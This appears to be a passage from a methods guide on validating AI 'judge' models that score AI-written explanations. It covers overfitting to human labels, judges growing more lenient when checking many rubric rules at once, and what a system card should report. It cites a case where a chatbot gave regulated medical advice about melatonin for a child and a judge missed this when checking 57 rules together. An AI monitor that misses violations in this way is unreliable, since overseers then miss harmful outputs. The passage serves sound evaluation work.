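Evaluators can make the opposite mistake by fitting the judge too closely to the human labels. If they adjust the prompt to fix cases where the judge and people disagree, the judge will do better on those cases than on new ones. A correction based on the same labels will underestimate the judge's errors on new cases. Arawjo therefore advises tuning the judge on one set of labels and calculating the correction on another.

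### Changes to the judge's instructions

*Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, states that validation of a model judge applies to the whole instrument, including the model version, prompt, rubric, rating scale and pass mark. For example, good agreement at one pass mark does not validate the judge at another.

Adding criteria to a rubric can change a judge's strictness even if the existing criteria aren't reworded. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues reported that judges become more lenient when they check many rules at once. In one example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the chatbot broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked only that rule, but not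 when it checked all 57 rules together.

The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested, and was almost always toward leniency. Further training of the judge and clearer rules reliably reduced it, but prompts that asked for structured reasoning did not. The effect may be smaller for explanations, because the rules tested concerned chatbot behaviour and a rubric for explanations usually has far fewer than 57 criteria. Still, an evaluator who validates a judge on accuracy alone can't assume that its specificity stays the same when it rates accuracy, scope, clarity and brevity together. Asking about each criterion separately avoids the problem but requires more calls to the judge.

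### Reporting a certified result

A developer might cite judge-rated explanations in a system card, a document that reports a model's capabilities and safety tests, or in an argument that a model is safe to release. Readers can't properly assess this evidence if they are told only that the judge "agrees with humans". In their reporting checklists, Arawjo and Fiedler between them ask for the judge's exact version and prompt, the method of choosing items for labelling, the human raters' background and agreement with one another, and the corrected estimate with its interval. Fiedler also asks for the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model being compared, which for interpretability means each explainer.

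When these figures are poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the formula that gives the most favourable result. With the judge from the running example and 200 labels, a developer could not report that 80% of its feature descriptions are good, or even that most are, because the 95% interval starts at 40%.
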